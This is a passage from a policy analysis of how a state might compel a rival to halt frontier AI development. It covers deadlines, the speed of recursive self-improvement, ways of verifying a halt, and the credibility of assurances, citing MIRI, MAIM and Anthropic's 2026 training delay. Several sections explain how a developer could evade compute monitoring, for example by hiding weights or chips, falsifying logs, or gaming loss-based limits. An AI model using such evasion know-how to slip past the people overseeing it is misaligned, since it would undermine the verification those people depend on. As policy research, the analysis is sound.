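| Work goes twice as fast | 8 | 10 | None |
| Deliberation takes 1 week | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The rival has the three weeks it needs only in the first and last rows. The last row shows the value of deciding in advance what to do, which doesn't require a government to know more about its rival.

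Progress might also speed up after the demander announces a deadline. In the original example, the demander issues the demand after seven weeks, when nine weeks of work remain. If the work then goes twice as fast, the rival will finish the project in four and a half weeks, a week and a half before the deadline.

The demander won't know the exact completion date. If its best estimate is 16 weeks but the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 20, the only safe deadline is two weeks, which the rival couldn't meet even if it wanted to. A longer deadline would be fairer but might expire too late.

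### How fast a recursion might go

The time available depends heavily on how quickly AI can improve AI. In the MIRI analysis, David Abecassis warns that an intelligence recursion might go too quickly for others to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja, replying to him, describe his fear as a recursion lasting days to weeks. They write that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty of time for rivals to disrupt it. Both articles date from 2025, and on this point both rely on expectations rather than measurements of automated research.

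Whether a deadline would work depends on where in the range of months to years the recursion falls. If the demander still needs ten weeks in all, a six-month recursion leaves the rival about 16 weeks, while a two-month recursion leaves it none.

Making a rival stop a project takes longer than disrupting it, so faster AI progress favours brute force over coercion. In the example, sabotage takes eight weeks for detection, deliberation and execution. A demand adds two weeks for verification and three for the rival to decide and comply, making 13 in total. If a recursion took ten weeks, the demander would have time to attack, but not to give the rival a realistic chance to stop first.

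In the example, if the work goes only 23% faster than expected, the rival has three weeks left, the minimum it needs. The tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues consider would cut 16 weeks of work to about 11 days. MIRI expects the help that AI gives researchers to increase smoothly, so there may be no obvious day to start counting.

One remedy is to make the demand earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, states could use inspections to enforce earlier red lines with wider safety margins. This could give the rival more time to comply, but the evidence of danger would be weaker, and the rival could more easily dismiss the demand as an attempt to hold it back.

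### Rushing to beat the deadline

A rival given a deadline also learns how long it has to finish. Schelling noted that an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner. Brookings' *Why Iraq Can't Be Deterred*, an opinion article, recounts that Saddam ordered a crash programme to build one nuclear weapon in August 1990, after realising that the United States might challenge his invasion. The programme failed because Iraq couldn't enrich enough uranium in time. Saddam gave the order months before the UN set its deadline, so leaving out the date may not prevent a rush if the threat itself is serious.

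An AI developer could hurry by using more chips, moving work to other sites or skipping safety tests. Suppose the project has nine weeks left when the demand arrives, three of them for safety testing, and extra chips could save another week. The rival could then finish in five weeks, before the six-week deadline. To prevent this, the demander would have to set a deadline of two weeks, leaving itself three weeks to verify compliance and carry out its threat. Two weeks is again too short for the rival to comply. The same problem arises if the rival could take five weeks to disperse the project beyond the reach of an attack.

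If the rival skipped safety tests in response to a demand meant to keep it from losing control of its AI, the threat would have made that loss of control more likely. But a rushed project may also fail, and a rival already moving as fast as it can has little speed to gain. There is no precedent, so it is hard to know how large this effect would be.

Setting separate deadlines for starting and finishing compliance, as Bush did in February 1991, could help. The demander might require the rival to end the training run within days but allow several weeks for inspections and the details of a settlement. This leaves the rival less time to rush the project, and it can keep doing safety research that doesn't advance the project. But the short first deadline also forces the rival's government to make its most important decision very quickly, when it may still suspect a trick.

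### Gradual pressure

The alternative to a deadline is to increase the pressure in steps. Schelling compared this to a driver who approaches a parked car slowly and nudges its fender instead of speeding towards it. If the other driver gives way, the first can keep pushing, and if not, he can stop without much damage. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly suggest escalating interventions to show growing discomfort with a project and a willingness to go further. Without a fixed date, there is no single moment when the rival can expose the demander as bluffing, and the rival can give way without visibly obeying an ultimatum.

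But each step takes time. If the demander needs two weeks to take each step and judge the response, five steps take ten weeks, and the rival in the example needs only nine to finish. If the pressure also halves the pace of the project, those nine weeks become 18, which is enough for all five steps. Against a project close to completion, cyberattacks that disrupt training therefore have an advantage over sanctions on unrelated trade, which may hurt the rival just as much without delaying the project. However, such cyberattacks also carry a greater risk of retaliation.

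The demander may have to end gradual pressure sooner than it would like. Bush turned from sanctions to the threat of war in 1990 partly because he worried that the coalition would not hold together long enough for sanctions to work.

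## Showing that the work has stopped

A deadline is useful only with visible compliance, meaning the demander can check whether its rival has stopped in time. Otherwise, the demander may punish a rival that halted or spare one that didn't. How much evidence the demander needs depends on what the rival has to stop.

### What "halt" could mean

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says a halt might have to cover pre-training, post-training and deployment. In pre-training, a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. Deployment means running the finished model for customers or the developer's own staff. Whoever demands the halt could target any of these stages, or insist that the rival surrender its chips or delete its weights.

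| What the rival does | What it achieves | How soon work could resume | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses one training run | Delays one model | Days | Perhaps a fall in power use, but not the reason for it |
| Stops all large training runs | Prevents larger models, but not better algorithms | Days to weeks | Activity at known sites |
| Stops automated research | Removes the likeliest cause of a sudden acceleration | Hours | Almost nothing |
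| Freezes deployment | Takes AI away from customers and, if the freeze covers internal use, from the project | Hours | Public services, but not internal use |
| Surrenders chips | Removes the means to train and run large models | Months to years | The chips it hands over, but not any it hides |
| Deletes weights | Forces the project to train its models again | Weeks to months, or minutes if a copy survives | The deletion of one copy |

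The proposed red line at intelligence recursion is meant to prevent automated research, but that is also the activity whose halt is hardest to observe. An AI system doing research can run on the same chips as one answering customers' questions, and a data centre may use about the same amount of power for either.

A halt is harder to verify if it is demanded late. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose stopping AI development before any system can automate AI research. They warn that once a model is dangerous to run, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which takes more invasive measures. A government that demands a halt only after recursive self-improvement has begun would already need those measures.

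A rival could delete a model's weights but easily keep a hidden copy. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Surrendering chips is much harder to reverse. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries scrapped their AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country that later wanted to resume might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still propose letting countries keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI. But a country that kept its chips could restart quickly, leaving others little time to intervene.

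Even if a rival stopped all large training runs, its AI could keep improving. MIRI points out that a finished model can improve considerably through post-training and better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

The length of the halt also affects what the demander has to check. For a pause of a few months, it mostly needs to watch existing sites. A halt of several years would give the rival time to build new ones in secret, so the demander would also need to look for those.

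### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, halted part of its own work, delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The main aims were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, roughly how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

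Delaying Anthropic's training run by six weeks, from November to January, may do very little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median postponement of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so a run begun in January can use better methods than one begun in November.

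Limits on research itself have a larger effect in the group's models. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60–90 days would delay it by about two months. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that capping the share of compute spent on making AI more capable at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

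These forecasts are very uncertain, and they come from a group that wants stronger limits. They also measure delays to different milestones. But a developer plausibly loses little by postponing one run if its researchers keep working. A demander that settled for a halt to the most visible part of a project might therefore gain only a few days of delay.

The public learned of Anthropic's training delay because Amodei chose to reveal it, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A hostile government would want more proof than an announcement. Anthropic was also not trying to show that a complete halt could work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

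### The terms of a draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted one of the more detailed sets of rules for checking a halt. Their paper appears in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could check compliance independently. The main terms are:

- **Training.** The agreement bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
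- **Chips.** Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 of them cost about $500,000.
- **Inspections.** Governments locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and give inspectors continuing physical access to them.
- **Research.** The agreement restricts work on better algorithms for general AI, and work that would make the rules harder to enforce. Governments check this through intelligence, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

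DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, enough that training it again would be illegal under the ban. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

They believe these rules would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them now, but concede that the political will doesn't exist. They suggest reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency measures. Anyone demanding that a rival halt within a few weeks would need many of the same measures, without the years of preparation or the rival's goodwill.

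### What each method can detect

Satellite imagery and power monitoring are the least intrusive methods because they don't require the rival's permission. Satellite images can show buildings, cooling equipment and electricity connections. How useful the two methods are depends on the size of the training run. The table below assumes that an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about half its theoretical maximum in a common number format, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment.

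| Operations in the training run | H100s needed to finish in 23 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10²² | 10 | 14 kilowatts |

A site drawing 140 megawatts is hard to hide, but 1.4 megawatts is no more than a large office building might use, and a rival willing to take longer could use even less power. Outside monitoring also can't show what the chips are doing. A rival could make its halt more convincing by shutting down whole sites, but it would also lose the ordinary business those sites do.

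A registry of chips would make hidden sites harder to supply. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so governments can track new ones fairly easily, but existing chips are harder to track. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some chips. They would combine sales records, intelligence, power data and challenge inspections, which are visits to sites where an inspector suspects a violation. Missing even a small share could matter. If a country had a million H100s and a registry missed 1% of them, those 10,000 could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about three weeks. The more chips a rival makes for itself, the less whoever is demanding the halt can learn from foreign manufacturers' records.

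Inspectors on site could examine the machines and request records of what they had run. Some American companies are beginning to accept a mild version of this. Amodei says Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. But a company agreeing to work with evaluators is very different from a government having to admit inspectors from its main adversary.

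On-chip mechanisms could reduce the need for visits. A chip might report its location or send cryptographic proof of what software it is running, which is called remote attestation. Scher and colleagues describe this technology as early-stage, and add that owners could decline to install the necessary update on chips that inspectors had never found. Hendrycks and Khoja are more hopeful. They wrote in September 2025 that recent work gave an early but promising picture of how states could verify locations and use AI to help inspect data centres.

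A halt to research needs more detailed records. The website for Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that each company log all its computing work, including who started it, which chips it used and what data went in. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check it. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version couldn't withstand strong pressure to cheat, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

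That might be good enough to slow a company down, but it would worry a demander that wanted a complete halt. If 6% of the compute from 100,000 H100s went unaccounted for, the rival could use it to finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in less than six weeks. Dean and Larsen also designed their audit for companies that face legal penalties for lying. A government determined to deceive a foreign power could order a company to falsify its logs.

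Researchers can reveal work that technical monitoring doesn't detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, so inspectors could plausibly interview many of them. A single whistleblower might expose a project that satellites had missed. But researchers may be loyal to their government or afraid of it, and inspectors would find it hard to protect anyone who talked.

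### Work that leaves little trace

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that some of these models advanced the frontier and that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude needs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ could miss highly capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead.

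In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. If frontier models take less compute than people thought, a cluster too small for anyone to monitor could become dangerous sooner. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all, so its most powerful ones may have used more.

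The disclosure does less damage to the draft agreement, because its ban begins at 10²⁴ operations, a hundred times lower. But that margin would shrink as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. One discovery could make that time much shorter. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

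This is why the draft agreement restricts research as well as training. Algorithm research is much harder to observe than training, because a person can have an idea anywhere and test it in a small experiment. The draft agreement would let anyone own ten H100s without monitoring, and in the earlier calculation those could carry out 10²² operations in 23 days. Inspectors would check that larger permitted runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar one would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research. They would therefore detect the research only when the rival used its discovery in a run they could inspect.

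Deciding which research counts is also difficult. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that a company can't escape by relabelling its work. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, which would also stop safety research and services for customers. They propose a narrower one that leaves out some of this work, but they would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that makes AI more capable. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That makes sense for slowing a company down, but a demander trying to prevent a breakthrough might worry about them.

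Another option is to measure the rival's models instead of its work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, but noted that loss doesn't capture what a model learns in post-training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that developers could game the measure. For instance, an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z" would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities suggested. A demander would also need access to the rival's models, and the rival might not show it the best one.

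### Proving a negative

A rival can prove that it has shut down one data centre, but not that it has no others. Each inspection that finds nothing makes a secret project less likely without ruling it out. Innocent activity may also look suspicious.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 rivals say they have halted and 30 are lying. The demander's monitoring catches 80% of the violators but wrongly flags 20% of the rivals that stopped. The demander will accuse 24 violators and 14 innocent rivals, so more than a third of its accusations will be wrong. Of the 62 rivals it clears, six will still be working in secret.

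Errors like these also weaken the threat. If the demander punishes every rival it accuses, a rival that secretly continues has an 80% chance of being punished, and one that halts has a 20% chance. Halting reduces the risk by 60 percentage points, so a punishment of 100 gives the rival only as much reason to halt as a punishment of 60 would with perfect monitoring. Better monitoring can therefore give the rival more reason to halt, just as a harsher punishment would. Accusing rivals on weaker evidence would catch more violators, but it would also punish more rivals that had complied.

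Jason Ross Arnold makes a broader case that states can't observe each other's AI work well enough, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Arnold's target is MAIM, and the article describes four problems:

- **Poor indicators.** Chips, compute and data centres are easy to count, but they may not show how close a project is to superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials because better algorithms had let its developers manage with less infrastructure.
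- **Speed.** A breakthrough might come and go before a rival's intelligence agencies understood it.
- **Dispersal.** Many companies do the work, often at several sites each, which stretches the agencies that have to watch them.
- **Spying.** Espionage to monitor a project looks much like espionage to steal from it, so watching more closely may itself cause a confrontation.

Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service and mistaking this for an attempt to build superintelligence quickly. The United States might then sabotage harmless work and provoke retaliation. In the opposite error, American agencies miss a powerful new model design and do nothing. A government that fears the second error more has a reason to attack on weak evidence.

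Once a rival has agreed to halt, the demander only has to judge whether certain activities have stopped, not how close the project is to superintelligence. A rival that wants to be believed can help the demander confirm that they have. Poor indicators of progress therefore matter less, especially if the demand is to shut down named sites. Speed and dispersal are still problems, because a rival could comply at those sites and make its breakthrough elsewhere.

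### Inspections that expose secrets

A rival that has stopped may still refuse inspections. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost identical and are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors would need deep access to tell them apart, and that access could expose algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces.

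Vaynman and Volpe conclude that governments should stop trying to limit AI itself. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that keeps military AI systems distinct from civilian ones, for example by requiring special hardware or digital watermarks. That could make later limits on particular weapons easier to check, but it wouldn't show that a rival had stopped trying to build a more powerful general model.

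Their objection is weaker against a ban on large training runs. If the demand covers every run above a certain size, inspectors need to know only how many chips there are and whether those chips are training something, not whether the model is meant for hospitals or missiles. A rival could allow that without handing over its algorithms. The objection is stronger against limits on research, because inspectors can't tell whether a method is new without examining it.

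Even simple inspections carry risks. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement they propose could leak sensitive information. Inspectors would also learn where a rival's chips are, which would help anyone planning to steal from the project or attack it.

### Demanding transparency by threat

Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI thinks states could avoid this problem only by threatening things that have no clear connection with dangerous AI. It calls this a kind of blackmail that seems unprecedented, and adds that states would have to examine any transparency they gained this way very carefully.

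Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. For example, no rival seems eager to find out how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring an American nuclear response. In their view, states can begin with the spying and sabotage they are already capable of, explain their concerns through continuing talks, and gradually add inspections. The threat gives governments a reason to accept verification measures they would otherwise be slow to adopt.

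This is a reasonable account of how deterrence might begin without good monitoring, but it is less helpful for a demand to halt. A rival can respond to a vague warning by staying well away from anything that might provoke an attack, but if it is told to stop, it needs to know what it must show and by when. Otherwise it could halt and still fail to satisfy whoever made the demand.

The demander could make the refusal of inspections its red line, because it doesn't need inspectors to see that a rival has turned them away. It could also first demand something visible from outside, such as powering down a large site, and ask for access afterwards. But a rival that had stopped all the work might still turn inspectors away to protect military secrets. The demander would then have to decide whether to attack a country that might already have done what it asked.

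## Assurances that a halt will not be exploited

A rival that expects an attack whether or not it stops has nothing to gain by stopping. Schelling's example is a gunman who says "one more step and I shoot". The threat works only if the other person believes he won't be shot if he stands still. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro note in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that Schelling thought such promises were harder to believe in compellence than in deterrence. A deterring state shows restraint by doing nothing, but a state that demands a mile of ground has to convince its target that it won't then demand a second mile. Perhaps only a long record of keeping its word can do that.

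Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, separates assurances from rewards. A reward gives the target something new, whereas an assurance is a statement that the threatened harm depends on the target's behaviour. Governments tend to neglect assurances. Pauly counted about 13 times as many threats as assurances in American National Security Strategy documents since 1987.

### Why compliance may bring no relief

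Some governments make demands only as cover for an attack they have already decided on. Even a sincere government may punish a target that has met one demand if it has tied other demands to the same punishment. A target that expects to be punished anyway has less reason to comply. Schelling noticed this in his own children, who defied him if they saw that he was "mad already".

A government also may not control everyone who can inflict the punishment. In 1757, a British garrison surrendered Fort William Henry to a French general who had agreed to let it retreat. France's Native allies, who felt cheated of their plunder, attacked the departing columns anyway.

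Complying can also reveal something that makes the demander want more. If a rival discloses a data centre that the demander didn't know about, the demander may wonder how many others there are. Pauly suggests that a demander can reduce the target's fear of further demands by telling the target what the demander already knows. In the AI case, that would also show the rival which sites the demander had missed.

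Pauly mainly argues that steps that make a threat more believable often make the assurance less believable. Planting malicious code in a rival's power grid, for example, would show that the side making the demand was ready to act, but the code would still be there after the rival halted.

### Why strength can get in the way

Strong states have a poor record in compellence, perhaps because their targets fear a reputation for giving way. Sechser (2010) adds in *Goliath's Curse* that a target may even fight a war it expects to lose in order to discourage later demands. The stronger state could solve the problem by asking for less or compensating the target for complying, but Sechser argues that military strength contributes to information problems that make such a bargain harder to reach.

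Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which doesn't require the target to care about its own reputation. If the target expects the stronger state to keep making intolerable demands whether or not it yields, it gives something up by yielding and gets nothing in return. On this account, a strong state most needs a reputation for restraint, meaning a record of leaving states alone once they have complied.

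Cebul and colleagues tested this in 2018 by asking 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over islands that Japan administers, and threatens to put pressure on American forces in the region if the United States refuses. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed for more.

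On five-point scales, Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.4 points and lowered belief in the assurance by about 0.2. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by about 0.3 and had no clear effect on belief in the threat. It also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

Chinese superiority made respondents more willing to concede overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. Cebul and colleagues think superiority could have the opposite effect if the threat were already very believable. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is far from that believable, so greater strength might still help the state making the demand. The respondents were also ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, and a government might give more weight to the risk of future demands.

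Assurances may not always be needed. In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Kydd and McManus find in a formal model that threats are widely useful, but assurances are necessary only when war would result without them.

### Promises that a shift in power can undo

A deal can fail even if both sides understand each other perfectly. Fearon and Powell showed how a commitment problem can cause this when one side is about to become much stronger. Both sides may prefer a deal to war, but the side gaining power cannot commit to honouring the deal later.

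Suppose two states are dividing benefits worth 100 a year for the next ten years. War would cost each of them 100, and the winner would take everything.

1. The rival has a 50% chance of winning a war now, so fighting is worth 400 to it on average. The same is true for the demander.
2. An even split would give each of them 500, so both prefer it to war.
3. After a year, the rival's chance of winning will fall to 20%. Fighting over the remaining nine years would then be worth only 80 to it.
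4. The demander could therefore cut the rival's share to 80 for those nine years without provoking a war.
5. Even if the rival received the whole 100 in the first year, it would expect only 180 in total. It does better to fight now.

Concessions can themselves shift bargaining power. When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland in 1938, it also lost its border fortifications. A rival that halts an AI project alone similarly gives up bargaining power immediately in return for good treatment later. It may refuse by continuing the project rather than by going to war, but its reason for refusing is the same.

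A reputation for restraint can reassure a rival that is unsure of the demander's intentions. It is less useful for a commitment problem, which it solves only if the demander values that reputation more than what it could gain by breaking its word.

### Libya, 2003 and 2011

Libya gave up its nuclear programme after the United States and Britain gave it assurances, and both countries later helped overthrow its government. Muammar Qaddafi had begun seeking nuclear weapons in 1970. American air strikes in 1986 made further threats believable, but Pauly argues that the threats failed because the United States wanted to remove Qaddafi, a demand he could not meet and survive. By the end of the 1990s, the United States had dropped this aim, but Qaddafi still feared that it would attack even if he disarmed.

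The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 made American threats even more believable, but it also made Qaddafi more afraid that the United States would try to overthrow him. In secret talks, he repeatedly sought assurances that it would not. The American and British governments kept officials who might have wrecked a deal out of the negotiations. They also showed the Libyans intelligence from inside the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani who had sold them nuclear equipment, so Qaddafi knew that a confession would reveal little new. In December 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its weapons of mass destruction.

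In 2011, Qaddafi faced an armed rebellion. The United States and European countries intervened, and American and British air power helped bring him down.

Historians and political scientists disagree about several parts of this story:

- **Why Qaddafi gave in.** President Bush and Vice President Cheney credited the Iraq War, and Cheney liked to point out that Libya's announcement came five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Pauly replies that Qaddafi seems to have been ready to concede before the capture, and that seeing it on television made him hesitate until another phone call reassured him.
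- **What he gave up.** Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials, describes the nuclear project as more of a plan than a programme. Pauly points to the hundreds of millions of dollars Libya spent, and to its leaders' belief in 2003 that they were a few years from a weapon.
- **Whether the West broke its promise.** Pauly says that it did, while Cebul and colleagues say only that the United States arguably did.

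Pauly's account of the timing is persuasive, but threats and assurances were both strong in December 2003, so the case can't show how much each contributed. The evidence is also one-sided, because Pauly relied partly on interviews with American and British participants, and nobody knows what happened to the Libyan government's archives.

The 2011 intervention in Libya was a response to the rebellion against Qaddafi and had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. But that would not reassure a government considering disarmament, which would be just as exposed whatever the reason for a later attack. It is less certain that keeping the nuclear programme would have saved Qaddafi, since Libya might never have managed to build a bomb.

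### What other governments concluded

In March 2011, while the intervention was still going on, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament "an invasion tactic", according to PRI (2011). The Japan Times' *Sanctions won't stop Pyongyang* (2016) gives a longer version of the statement, in which the ministry said that the West had sugar-coated the tactic with talk of guaranteed security and better relations. Kim Jong Un later said that he had learned "a lesson from the Middle Eastern countries", according to the Wilson Center's *North Korea’s Lesson from Gaddafi*.

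North Korea also used these statements to justify a programme it already had. The Japan Times article says events in Libya reinforced a belief North Korea's government had long held, so it is hard to know whether they changed any decision.

Other governments were relieved that Libya had disarmed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The “Libya Model” and What’s Next in North Korea* quotes an unnamed South Korean who expected a collapsing North Korea to threaten nuclear use, "a problem that we've been spared in Libya". Libya's disarmament can therefore encourage one government to demand disarmament and another to refuse it.

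Assurances still had some value after Libya, however. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, only four years after Qaddafi's fall. Pauly attributes this partly to American efforts to separate the nuclear dispute from disagreements over Iran's missiles and foreign policy. The United States later withdrew from that agreement, which gives a future rival another reason to doubt American assurances.

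### Why a growing lead weakens the promise

A demander that keeps building its own AI systems is asking its rival to accept inferiority that may be permanent. It may promise not to exploit the halt, but the rival has to judge how the demander will behave once it is much more powerful.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the closely related problem of how the United States could persuade its adversaries not to attack while it builds powerful AI, by showing that it would not use that AI to threaten their survival. The hardest case Patell and Guest consider assumes that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way in every area of power, though they doubt that gaining one will necessarily be possible.

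In their model, the American government is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal of restraint, and its adversary decides whether to attack. If there is no attack, the United States gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. They compare several kinds of signal:

- **Costs paid whatever happens**, such as money spent to show goodwill. These don't work, because an aggressive government would pay them too. It has even more to gain from avoiding an attack.
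- **Costs paid only for breaking the promise**, such as a damaged reputation. These work in the basic model only if they are at least as large as an aggressive government's gain from dominance.
- **Costs the government can recover by keeping its promise**, such as assets that another country holds. These are more promising, but they too must outweigh the gain from dominance.

The second result implies that a growing lead makes the demander's promise less credible. If the penalty for breaking its word is 120 and dominating its rival would be worth 100, the demander will keep its word. If another year of research raises the value of dominance to 500, it won't. The penalty may also shrink, since a dominant state has less to fear from other countries' disapproval.

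The demander's intentions may change as well. A new president might not share the last one's restraint, or the same president might become more ambitious once dominance was within reach. Patell and Guest show that the possibility of such a change can make an otherwise believable signal fail.

They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which adversaries are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is close to it, and whether it would abuse it. Several weak measures together might be enough to prevent an attack in these cases. They suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. An adversary might also need reassurance only until it catches up. But this wouldn't reassure a rival that had halted, because it could not catch up while it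 kept to the deal.

### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows when two countries might both hold back. Each country chooses cautious or accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one will build AGI and receive A, while the other receives B. Their chances of winning are equal if they make the same choice, but a cautious country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both suffer a penalty c, which represents dangers such as losing control of AI.

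Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If a country gains more than c by accelerating while the other is cautious, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If it gains less than c, they are in a coordination game, where mutual caution and a race are both stable.

The table gives one country's average payoff when A is 100, B is 40 and x is 30%, numbers chosen here for illustration.

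| This country's choice | c = 10, other cautious | c = 10, other accelerates | c = 20, other cautious | c = 20, other accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 48 | 70 | 38 |
| Accelerated | 72 | 60 | 62 | 50 |

A country that accelerates while the other holds back gains 2 if the cost is 10 and loses 8 if the cost is 20. But in both cases, a country that holds back while the other accelerates loses 12, so it needs to be confident that the other is holding back too.

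The RAND model doesn't include threats, but adding one shows why the demander's own conduct matters. With a cost of 10, an expected punishment just above 2 would keep the rival cautious if the demander were cautious too, but the punishment would have to exceed 12 if the demander were racing.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, where AGI may arrive in any round. Caution is easier to sustain when AGI seems distant and gradual progress brings large benefits in the meantime, because a country that breaks the deal loses the gains from future cooperation. As AGI becomes more likely in the next round, those gains count for less, so a deal that held for years could break down.

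In the model, the two countries are identical and agree about the risks. The cautious option is to slow development rather than halt it. The model is therefore more useful for showing which changes would make cooperation easier than for predicting what the United States and China would do.

### A matching halt

The most direct remedy is for the demander to stop as well. Its lead would then stop growing, so the rival wouldn't have to trust it to use a larger lead kindly. As in the earlier model of the rival's choice, this lowers the pressure needed to secure a halt by as much as the rival fears falling behind. The demander would have to accept inspections of its own sites, and each side would want to know that the other could not restart first.

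The obvious objection is that the side demanding the halt gives up its lead, which may be its main protection if the rival cheats. Even Mazarr, who favours mutual restraint, wants the United States to avoid falling decisively behind.

One reply is that a halt preserves the lead of the country demanding it. That country keeps its better models and larger stock of chips, and loses only the chance to get further ahead. An adaptation of the RAND model shows when this reply holds. If racing subtracts 10 from the leader's payoff, a leader with a 70% chance of winning would expect a payoff of 72 from racing. If both countries slowed down and it kept that 70% chance, it would expect 82. If the slowdown reduced its chance to 50%, it would expect only 70 and would do better to race.

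The argument therefore depends on whether the lead would survive the halt. It might not if the rival could steal weights or continue research in secret, or if the demander had more trouble restarting its private companies than the rival did. A demander with a large lead also has more to lose from a matching halt, but the rival has the most reason to doubt such a demander's promises.

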